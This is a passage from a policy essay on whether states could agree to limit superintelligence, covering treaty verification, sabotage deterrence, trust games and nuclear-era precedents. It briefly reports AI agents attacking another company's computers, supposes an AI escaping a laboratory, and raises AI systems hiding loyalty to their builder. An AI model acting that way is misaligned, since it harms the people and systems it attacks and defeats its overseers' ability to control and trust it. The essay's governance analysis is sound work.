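The draft is also a year old. Scher and colleagues thought it would have been technically sufficient in 2025, provided that countries stopped before anyone had trained a dangerous model. They warned that once AI could do much of the work of AI research, a treaty would have to control how people used existing models as well as how they trained new ones. METR's October estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that AI may be close to this threshold or already past it, so a treaty signed now would probably need to be more intrusive than their draft.

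### Threats instead of treaties

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on fear of sabotage to restrain states. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it in 2025 with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project to stop the rival from gaining a strategic monopoly, covertly if possible and by open attack if necessary. If every state knows this, none has much to gain by racing for dominance. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the mutual assured destruction that helped to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other.

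They think states are already in this situation and should make it more stable. Governments could tell one another which projects would provoke a response, and build large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They could also use AI to inspect each other's projects without revealing secrets, which would reduce the risk of an attack based on a false alarm.

The proposal has an advantage over a treaty because a state only has to believe that its rivals are afraid and able to act, without trusting anyone's promises. That is easy to believe of the United States and China, but Brazil could not pose such a threat, so deterrence would protect it only if a stronger state shared its interests.

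Deterrence works best when everyone can recognise the act it is meant to prevent. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a bid for superintelligence might look like an ordinary company training its next model. Because AI is hard to measure, a government could strike too early and hit a harmless project, or wait for better evidence and act too late.

Sabotage might also fail to stop the project. A state can rebuild a damaged data centre, and a copy of the model might survive elsewhere. Each government would also want to hide and protect its most important work from sabotage, which would make it harder for the others to tell whether that work threatened them. The target might also retaliate, and it might have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman list sabotage and war among the dangers of racing, whereas Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the threat of sabotage to restrain states.

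Threats and treaties could work together. MIRI's draft starts with diplomacy and sanctions against violators, but would allow members to disrupt a project if those failed. Brundage's distinction suggests that a threat to enforce an agreed limit is clearer than a threat to act whenever a rival seems to be getting too strong.

### How much trust a state needs

A simple game shows what checking can add. Two states each decide whether to hold back or race. The payoffs are made up, and higher is better.

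| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **A state holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **A state races** | 3 | 2 |

Each state does best if both hold back, and worst if it holds back while the other races. Suppose the outcome is worth 4 to a state if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back alone. If *p* is the chance that the other state will hold back, then holding back is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

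A state that is 60% sure that its rival will hold back will therefore race, even though it would prefer an agreement. If the rival knows this, it will race too, even if its intentions were peaceful. The two states can end up with payoffs of 2 each instead of 4 because each doubted the other.

Suppose checking gives a state some warning, so that holding back alone is worth 1 instead of 0. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and the confidence a state needs that the other will also hold back falls from two-thirds to one-half.

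If the honest state catches a secret race in time, it can resume its own programme and get 2, the same as if both had raced from the start. Otherwise it gets 0. A 50% chance of catching the race in time therefore gives it an expected payoff of 1. The table shows how the required trust falls as checking improves.

| Chance of catching a secret race in time | Value of holding back alone | How sure a state must be of the other |
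|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 67% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 1.5 | 33% |
| 90% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 100% | 2 | 0% |

In this game, perfect checking would replace trust. Checking that caught every violation a year too late would be useless, so the speed of detection matters as much as its accuracy.

The result also depends on states preferring a shared halt to victory. If racing alone were worth 5, each state would race even if it were certain the other would hold back. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Aschenbrenner in effect expects. Checks that only warned the honest state would not solve it, because the cheat could still win. The checks would have to lead to a response that stopped the cheat from winning. If a cheat caught in time got only 2, the checks would have to catch more than a third of cheats before a state would hold back, even with a rival it fully trusted.

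### When self-interest favours a pause

Critics of a moratorium often assume that racing is always in a state's interest. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has argued that if the United States paused alone it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models the choice between two states to see when that assumption holds. Two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The model has four variables:

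- The capability gap is how far one state leads the other in computing power, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where winning brings no advantage, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of catastrophe, *C*, is how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence, compared with a safe victory worth 1. It can be larger than 1, because extinction would be a greater loss than victory is a gain.
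- Technological uncertainty is how unsure the states are about whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take.

Each state either races, or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. Pausing slows a state down, but one with a large enough lead could still win. The paper assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and supports this figure with surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Typical estimates for human extinction alone are around 5%. These surveys of opinion make 15% a reasonable assumption, but no experiment has measured the risk.

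A simplified calculation with invented chances of winning shows how the variables work together. Suppose a state's rival has paused, racing would raise the state's own chance of winning from 50% to 80%, and the winner takes everything. Let victory be worth 1 and a catastrophe be worth −*C*. Pausing is then worth 0.5, while racing, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, is worth 0.85 × 0.8 − 0.15*C*, or 0.68 − 0.15*C*. The state should therefore pause if *C* is above 1.2, which means it thinks a catastrophe would be somewhat worse than victory would be good. If the loser still got 30% of what the winner got, the state should pause at any *C* above about 0.54.

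If the rival is racing, it might cause the catastrophe even if the state pauses, so the state needs a higher *C* to justify pausing. The model produces four "strategic worlds", depending on how each state weighs the danger against the prize.

| World | What the states do | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Both think a catastrophe would be so bad that racing is not worth it |
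| Trust | Both pause if they expect the other to, and otherwise both race | Both prefer a shared pause, but neither wants to pause alone |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the state behind races | The leader can probably win anyway, while the other sees a small chance to overtake and fears catastrophe less |
| Preemption | Both race | Each fears being overtaken more than it fears catastrophe |

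The game above is an example of the Trust world, where better checking can turn a race into a pause. In the Preemption and Subversion worlds, at least one state would race even if it trusted the other completely, so an agreement would need both checking and penalties large enough to deter that state.

States become more likely to pause as they come to see catastrophe as worse. A pause is also more likely when the winner's advantage is smaller, because a state that could accept losing has less reason to take risks. Some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible has the same effect, since neither side can be sure that racing would succeed. States are most likely to rush when they are almost level.

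This last result gives some support to Amodei's argument that the United States needs a longer lead in order to slow down. But in the Subversion world, the leader's caution gives its rival an opportunity. A longer lead could make the United States willing to pause while China still wanted to catch up, unless China also feared catastrophe.

The paper finds only limited room for a moratorium today but predicts more as fear of AI grows. It cites the 30,000 people who signed a 2023 call for a six-month pause, and polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. But the model depends on what leaders think, not the public, and in September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Public opinion matters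 to the extent that leaders have to answer to it, and Trump has to more than Xi does.

The model also represents each state as a single actor with two choices, and a pause as perfectly safe. Real governments could slow down a little, pretend to pause, or allow one company to race while restraining another. The model is more useful for showing why a moratorium could be rational than for predicting whether states will agree to one.

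### What inspectors could and could not see

Large data centres are the easiest part of an AI programme to find. An H100 chip can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, a training run of 10²⁷ operations in 100 days would need about 230,000 chips. With cooling and other equipment, they would use roughly 300 megawatts, enough for a small city. Satellites could see the buildings, and records of chip sales and electricity use would help identify them.

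A much smaller project would be harder to find. At the same speed, a run of 10²⁴ operations, the most that MIRI's draft allows, would need only about 230 chips and 300 kilowatts. The chips would cost around $7 million at 2025 prices and fit in a large room. One such run would matter little today because people already have much stronger models. But better methods could make small runs dangerous, so checks on chips would become steadily less useful unless the ban on research also worked.

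New chips are fairly easy to track from the factory, because few companies can make them. Existing chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues want intelligence agencies and police to find them by combining supply records, mandatory reports, whistleblower tips and short-notice inspections. They reject a voluntary register because each government would assume that the other was hiding some chips. The smuggling of advanced chips into China, despite American export controls, supports their argument.

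Export controls could also make tracking harder in the long run. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Bessent thought China was probably many years behind. But if China succeeds in building its own supply, inspectors would have to count chips from Chinese factories, and Washington would know much less about those than about Nvidia's.

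An inspector who finds a chip still has to determine whether it is training a new model or running an existing one, which is called inference. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access for now, but they hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms inside the chips will eventually make this distinction and reduce the need for visits. A chip can in principle report remotely on the software it is running, but this technology is at an early stage, and an owner could fail to install the necessary update.

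The distinction between training a model and using it is also becoming less clear. Developers now train models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of problems and rewarding the successful attempts. Most of the computing in that process looks like ordinary use. An inspector might need to see the code, and possibly the model, to tell the difference. The government being inspected would worry that the inspector would take those secrets home.

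Research is even harder to check, because a better training method can be a few pages of mathematics. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the most important work. Inspectors could interview them, governments could protect whistleblowers, and intelligence agencies could notice if leading researchers stopped publishing or vanished from their jobs. Inspectors would permit only methods on an agreed list in approved training runs, so an unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

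Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, as much as roughly two years of ordinary progress. A secret discovery of that size could let a cheat do much more with a small collection of chips before anyone noticed. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will need to know about a secret project, so interviews and whistleblowers will reveal less.

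Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside companies, where they would see more than outsiders could. But Anthropic redacted much of METR's assessment, and it would presumably let Chinese inspectors disclose even less. If the two governments could find inspectors they both trusted, a treaty could limit those inspectors to reporting whether a company had broken the rules. Each government would then have to trust the inspectors' verdict without seeing the evidence.

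Secret sites are the hardest problem, because inspectors can confirm what is happening at the places they know about but cannot prove that no others exist. The Soviet Union ran a vast secret biological weapons programme after joining the treaty that banned such weapons. A secret programme to build AI at the scale of today's leading companies would be easier to spot than a biological laboratory because it would need so many chips and so much electricity, but a small AI research team might be no easier to spot than the laboratory.

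Even perfect inspectors could not stop a state from openly leaving the agreement. MIRI's draft lets the chips remain in use, so a government that left could start training almost at once. If the chips and their factories were destroyed, rebuilding might take a decade or more, which would give others time to respond, but people would lose the AI they already use. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version because they thought governments were more likely to accept it. Members therefore depend on quick detection and on each other's willingness to act.

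Checking can therefore replace much of the trust needed for large, visible projects, but much less of it for research or small sites. In the simple game, a state might be 90% sure of detecting a giant secret data centre but far less sure of detecting a new method. If the greatest danger comes from the method, the lower probability is the relevant one.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

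The United States and China are a long way from inspecting each other's data centres. They held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and Sandia, an American government laboratory, later called the results "modest" in *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The delegations were badly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials.

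That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. The new administration abandoned the channel within months and did not have to break any formal agreement to do so.

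Talks resumed in September 2026, after OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and calls for regulation grew. On 20 September Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This made agreement easier, but it also set aside the policy that Beijing most often cites as evidence of American intentions.

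Trump and Xi approved the idea at their summit in Washington that week. They agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about the technology's risks and benefits. The White House called this a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", because the Trump administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", and said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026". The Chinese government called it an "AI Dialogue" and said "in November", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American name refers to AI in general and does not mean the two governments have agreed on any limits to superintelligence in the sense used here.

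In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the talks to cover how to test advanced models before release and how to keep humans in command. A week later, the two governments had still not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If a Chinese company's agents attacked another company's computers, as OpenAI's did in July, Beijing would have to judge for itself whether the attack was serious enough to report.

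Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. This would go further than the Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention a military agreement. It says Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain "under human control".

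The accounts are compatible, but they leave unclear whether China believes it has made the promise Bessent described. Neither mentions a separate session of the dialogue, so it is also uncertain whether officials held the November talks on testing and incidents that the two governments had announced.

The military promise would be almost impossible to verify. If a commander approved an AI's plan after ten seconds, that would count as human involvement, and a rival could not tell from outside whether the commander had thought about it. The promise may still be sincere, since both armed forces have their own reasons to keep control of their weapons. But it requires little sacrifice from either side, so it is weak evidence of how either would behave with a large lead.

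The incident channel could be more useful. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and began attacking computers in both countries, a quick warning could keep even hostile governments from blaming each other. But each government decides what to report, so the channel cannot reveal a project that one of them wants to hide. It would not change the payoffs in the trust game unless it led to inspections or some other independent check.

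In the same interview, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts nevertheless see room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management, where both are vulnerable.

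MIRI's researchers propose reaching their treaty in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures, and the channel could serve as a first stage. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The two governments could next agree on what counts as a serious incident, which would at least let each notice when the other had failed to report one.

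## What states did with earlier technological leads

The closest precedent for a lead in superintelligence is the atomic bomb, which only the United States had from 1945 to 1949. The United States did not use its monopoly to conquer anyone, and in 1946 it offered to hand the technology to an international authority. The Soviet Union saw the offer as a way to keep the monopoly, and historians still disagree about how far that was true.

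### The nuclear monopoly

President Harry Truman gave safety as the reason for keeping the atomic bomb secret. On 9 August 1945, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, he said on the radio that the bomb was "too dangerous to be loose in a lawless world" and that the United States and Britain would keep the secret until they had found a way to control it.

Some officials also hoped to gain something from the American head start. In July, Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had written to Truman that before sharing the bomb, the United States should explore how its lead could help bring about political reform in Russia. By September he had changed his mind. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* warned of a secret arms race "of a rather desperate character". Stimson now thought it mattered less whether the Soviets took four years or twenty to build a bomb than whether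 they would be willing partners when they had it.

The American nuclear monopoly brought less influence than American leaders had expected. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of early attempts to control the bomb, reports that Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to cooperation after finding that the bomb did not help him in talks with the Soviets. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, argues that the bomb was too destructive to be useful in the political struggles of those years. It did not prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia or the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, or Mao's victory in the Chinese civil war in 1949.

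Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, wanted to use force before the Soviet Union could build its own atomic bomb. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had gone to prison for opposing the First World War, also supported this under some conditions. Russell believed that a war in which both sides had atomic bombs would be a catastrophe, and that only international control could prevent it. He thought the Soviet Union would probably not accept control voluntarily, but might if the West threatened war. If it refused, he reasoned, a war fought while only one side had the bomb would at least be short.

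Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, distinguishes this threat from the call for immediate war that critics often accuse Russell of making. In 1947 Russell thought it "highly probable" that the Soviet government would give way. It would have lost the right to arm itself and make war, but could have remained socialist. By May 1948 he was less hopeful, and his threat was close to a plan for war because he expected to have to carry it out. In a private letter he still supported the threat, but wrote, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

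Russell had no stake in American dominance. He recommended an ultimatum because he feared for humanity, but a state seeking dominance might have issued the same one.

Truman never issued it, partly because it might not have worked. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. It had trouble assembling and delivering them and did not know where to find many of its targets. The Soviet army had 175 divisions and would probably have occupied Europe for at least a year. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that a war would have killed millions of Soviet people and hundreds of thousands or even millions in US-allied countries.

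The United States also had reasons for restraint other than weakness. Americans were tired of war and wanted their soldiers home, and some policymakers thought starting another war would betray the country's principles. Others were complacent. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said the Soviets would need 20 years to build a bomb, but they tested one in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe think better intelligence about Soviet progress could have made a strike more likely, so American restraint rested partly on overestimating how long the Soviets would need.

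Outsiders had little chance of knowing which of these restraints mattered most. Most members of Congress did not even know how many atomic bombs the United States had. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" Senator Brien McMahon asked in a 1949 speech, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010). The government did not release official figures for those years until 1993.

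American secrecy about the atomic bomb is weak evidence that safety was a pretext. In 1946 Congress cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain, which had helped build the bomb. A government would have done this whether it feared the bomb's spread or wanted to keep the bomb for itself. But the United States also kept building bombs, and it made only one serious offer to put them under international control.

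### The Baruch Plan

The offer began with a committee that Byrnes set up in January 1946 under Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official. Its expert advisers, led by David Lilienthal, included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who was the main author of the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report.

The report held that inspections alone would not work. A country could use the same uranium and much of the same equipment for power stations or bombs, so inspectors would constantly have to judge its intentions. The report therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own every uranium mine and run every dangerous plant in the world. Countries could still run safer facilities under licence. If anyone else operated a dangerous plant, that alone would be a violation, so inspectors would not have to judge intent.

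The authority would spread its plants across many countries, so that no country would end up with all of them if the agreement collapsed and governments seized the plants on their territory. The authority would also do its own research, because it could not recognise a new way of making bombs unless it understood the science as well as any government did.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the proposal to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch kept the proposed authority but gave private companies a larger role in mining. He also added swift punishment for violators and insisted that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council give up their veto over it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," he said on 14 June 1946, in a speech reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946).

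The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. Baruch said that a country giving up a winning weapon "must have more than words to reassure it". He estimated that if a government seized one of the authority's plants, it might be able to build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse.

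| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| What comes first | An authority to control atomic energy, and a survey of the world's uranium | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| When the United States gives up its bombs | After the controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Who punishes violators | The United Nations, with no veto | Each country, under its own laws |
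| The Security Council veto | Does not protect violators | Applies to all atomic matters |

The American and Soviet plans for controlling atomic weapons each required the other side to take the first serious risk. Under the American plan, the Soviets would reveal their uranium supplies and open their country to inspectors while the United States still had bombs. If the talks then broke down, American planners would know much more about which Soviet targets to bomb. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would destroy its bombs without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

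Henry Wallace, the US secretary of commerce, pointed out in a letter to Truman that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium. The United States was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to go ahead. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because Washington could have learned what it wanted and then walked away without giving anything up.

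Negotiators spent much of their time on the formal veto, although Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty by building bombs, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a veto could not stop them from fighting. By making the veto a matter of principle, Baruch gave the Soviets an easy reason to refuse and left himself little room to compromise.

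In late October 1946, Soviet Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the UN that the Baruch Plan was a device for preserving the American atomic monopoly. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, describes the correspondence between Molotov and Stalin at the time. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned that Moscow looked weak because it seemed to oppose all inspection. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for permanent inspection bodies, but they would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

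At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none for a report that included Baruch's proposals, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Since the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, it effectively had no chance of being adopted, though the talks continued until 1949.

### Was the offer sincere?

Some historians think the Baruch Plan was propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe cite Shane Maddock's *Nuclear Apartheid* for the view that Baruch designed it as "an obvious propaganda ploy". They report wider agreement that Baruch did not try very hard to reach a deal, because he expected failure to leave the United States ahead in atomic weapons for decades. They write that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope of a deal and was negotiating mainly so that it could blame the Soviets for the failure.

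Other American actions made the offer harder to believe. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the talks. Groves was secretly trying to buy up the world's uranium, and had claimed the previous December that the organisation set up to do this controlled 97% of world output. In his letter, Wallace listed the tests, the bombers and the foreign air bases, and warned that the country would seem to be "only paying lip service to peace at the conference table" (History Matters).

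Other historians think the offer was sincere, or nearly so. *Truman Foreign Policy*, an essay defending the president, says that the critics who doubted his sincerity had "not proved a single one of their points". Zaidi and Dafoe themselves find every sign that the people who wrote the Acheson-Lilienthal report believed in it. The official history in OSTI's *international control* gives a defensive reason for keeping the bombs until the end. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet army was still in Europe, and the bomb compensated for the shortage of American troops.

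The evidence on the Baruch Plan fits mixed motives better than a pretext. Oppenheimer wanted to prevent an arms race. Baruch wanted a deal only if it carried almost no risk, and did not want to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. Truman was interested at first, then decided that concessions would not change Soviet behaviour. The plan Baruch took to the United Nations was partly a sincere attempt at international control of atomic energy and partly a negotiating position that suited the United States whether it succeeded or failed.

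Soviet motives make the offer still harder to judge. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and 40 years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that Boudreaux and colleagues concluded that Moscow rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will never find such plans fair. Holloway's evidence suggests that Stalin might have refused even a fair plan.

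A state risks almost nothing by making an offer that the other side is sure to refuse. If American officials thought there was a 5% chance that the Soviets would accept, they were risking only a twentieth of what they would have risked by making the same offer to a willing partner. They promised in the plan to put the American bomb under international control, but an insincere government could have made that promise with little risk too. Halting bomb production during the talks would have been a better signal of sincerity. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked at the time why the plan allowed the United States to go on making bombs.

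A halt would not have solved the underlying problem. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspection system could have satisfied both sides, because one thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown it which Soviet sites to bomb. They think agreement would have required very different circumstances, such as equal military strength or a Soviet government willing to accept a junior role.

### Atoms for Peace and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

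By December 1953, when President Dwight Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, the Soviet Union and Britain also had atomic bombs. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) describes the programme as a more modest successor to the Baruch Plan. The United States would share some of its knowledge of nuclear power with countries that promised not to build weapons. The programme led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The agency inspects nuclear sites but does not own the world's uranium, which by then had turned out to be too common for anyone to control all of it.

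Moscow called the Atoms for Peace programme American propaganda, and it did win the United States friends and customers. But it also gave other countries technology useful enough to be dangerous. India used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes, to make the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, recognises the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they had tested a weapon before 1967. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI requires every member to pursue negotiations "in good faith" to end the nuclear arms race and bring about disarmament.

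India refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A few months after India tested more nuclear weapons in 1998, Jaswant Singh, an adviser to its prime minister, attacked the treaty in a *Foreign Affairs* article titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid". Singh argued that five countries claimed a right to protect themselves with weapons they denied to everyone else. This argument helped India justify its own bombs, but the inequality is plain in the treaty's text.

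The five have not kept the spirit of Article VI. The American stockpile had already peaked in 1967, at 31,255 warheads according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, but the Soviet arsenal kept growing until the 1980s. Both countries later made deep cuts under separate bilateral agreements. More than half a century after the treaty took effect, none of the five has given up its nuclear weapons.

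The treaty has done much better at limiting the spread of weapons. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but even today only nine do. Only India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa have built their first bomb since the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty was not the only reason, since many countries had American or Soviet protection and others could not afford a bomb. But it gave governments inspections and a common rule, so a country that went without the bomb could be more confident that its neighbours were doing the same.

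Many countries probably accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, despite its unequal terms, because it helped keep the bomb from their rivals. Brazil could see a benefit in Argentina not having the bomb even if it doubted that Washington would disarm. A ban on superintelligence outside the leading state could offer other countries similar protection from one another, but it would protect a country much less if the state it most feared was the leader.

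The United States sometimes enforced the rule to its own disadvantage. It pressed Taiwan and South Korea, which it was protecting, to abandon their nuclear weapons programmes. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter stopped American companies from separating plutonium, which can be used in bombs, from used reactor fuel, hoping that other countries would stop too. The ban was a costly signal because it hurt an American industry, but France, Britain and Japan continued their own programmes, and Ronald Reagan lifted it in 1981.

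The United States made exceptions to the rules on nuclear exports when doing so suited it. In 2008 it persuaded the other main suppliers of nuclear technology to let India buy reactors and fuel, although India had stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs. American officials argued that the deal would bring more of India's civilian reactors under inspection. The deal also helped the United States win over a partner against China.

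### The case for war in Iraq

Error and pretext are harder to separate in the claims about Iraqi weapons that preceded the invasion of March 2003. The American and British governments said that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that he was presenting "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". After the invasion, American-led investigators found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

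Officials had reasons to believe much of what they said. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had hidden a nuclear weapons programme from inspectors while it was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Even governments that opposed the war suspected that Saddam still had something. In 2005 a commission appointed by President George W. Bush concluded that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraqi weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed those judgments, but it had no authority to investigate how politicians had used them.

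Other evidence suggests that the decision to invade Iraq came before the case for it. The minutes of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in July 2002 record Britain's foreign intelligence chief, just back from Washington, as saying that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction as the core reason for war because it was the one reason everyone could agree on.

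The weapons inspections in Iraq are a better test of American motives than what anyone said. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the nuclear inspections, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Hans Blix, who led the search for chemical and biological weapons, said his work needed months more. A government worried only about weapons would have had good reason to wait. The United States replied that Iraq was still not cooperating fully and had deceived inspectors before, and it invaded about two weeks later.

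Some officials probably believed the claims more readily because they already wanted the war. A government that convinces itself this way is neither lying nor making an honest mistake. The state leading in AI could likewise persuade itself that a rival was secretly close to superintelligence, then attack based on intelligence that nobody else could check.

### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold code machines to governments, and Switzerland's neutrality made it seem trustworthy. In February 2020 The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the company in 1970. The two agencies rigged many of its machines so that their analysts could read the messages.

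More than 120 countries bought from the company, including Iran, India, Pakistan and several American allies. The Soviet Union and China suspected that it had Western ties and stayed away. Iran became suspicious later, and in 1992 it arrested one of the company's salesmen, who did not know who owned the company. German officials were uneasy about spying on allies, and Germany sold its share in the early 1990s. The CIA remained an owner until 2018.

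Crypto AG is the clearest pretext among these cases because the stated purpose of its machines was false. Customers were paying for protection from the kind of spying that the operation carried out. An American official could still argue that the operation made the world safer, for example by revealing what hostile governments were planning.

Some proposals call for the first state with superintelligence to share its benefits, but other states might be unable to check what they received. Brazil could test a medicine before giving it to patients. If Washington or Beijing supplied an AI system to run Brazil's hospitals or power grid, Brazil might have no way to find a hidden loyalty to the country that built it. A more capable system might be better at concealing one.

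### What a handful of cases can support

The four tests for a pretext give different results from case to case.

| Case | Did the leader accept the same limits? | Did the measure fit the danger? | Did outsiders get checks or benefits? | Did it last when it became inconvenient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic secrecy, 1945–49 | No | Yes, it covered allies too | Only if they accepted the Baruch Plan | The monopoly ended too soon to tell |
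| Baruch Plan | Yes, but only at the end | Yes | Yes, both on paper | Nobody put it into practice |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | No | Mostly | Benefits, but few checks on the five | Sometimes |
| Iraq weapons claims | Partly, since the US kept its nuclear weapons | Not once inspectors found so little | No, much of the evidence was secret | No, the occupation went on without any weapons |
| Crypto AG | No | No, the machines exposed their users | Neither | No |

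The United States was more willing to share benefits than to accept limits. The same was true of Intelsat, where it shared satellites but at first kept most of the votes. This record supports a mild version of the pretext thesis, in which a leader cares about safety but also writes the rules in its own favour. It is weaker evidence that a leader will use its advantage to dominate everyone.

The evidence for both conclusions is weak. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear years amount to a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. If states in that position attacked their rivals four times out of five, there would still be a 20% chance of seeing restraint in the only case on record. The other cases involve smaller advantages, and all mainly concern the United States, so they provide little evidence about how China would behave.

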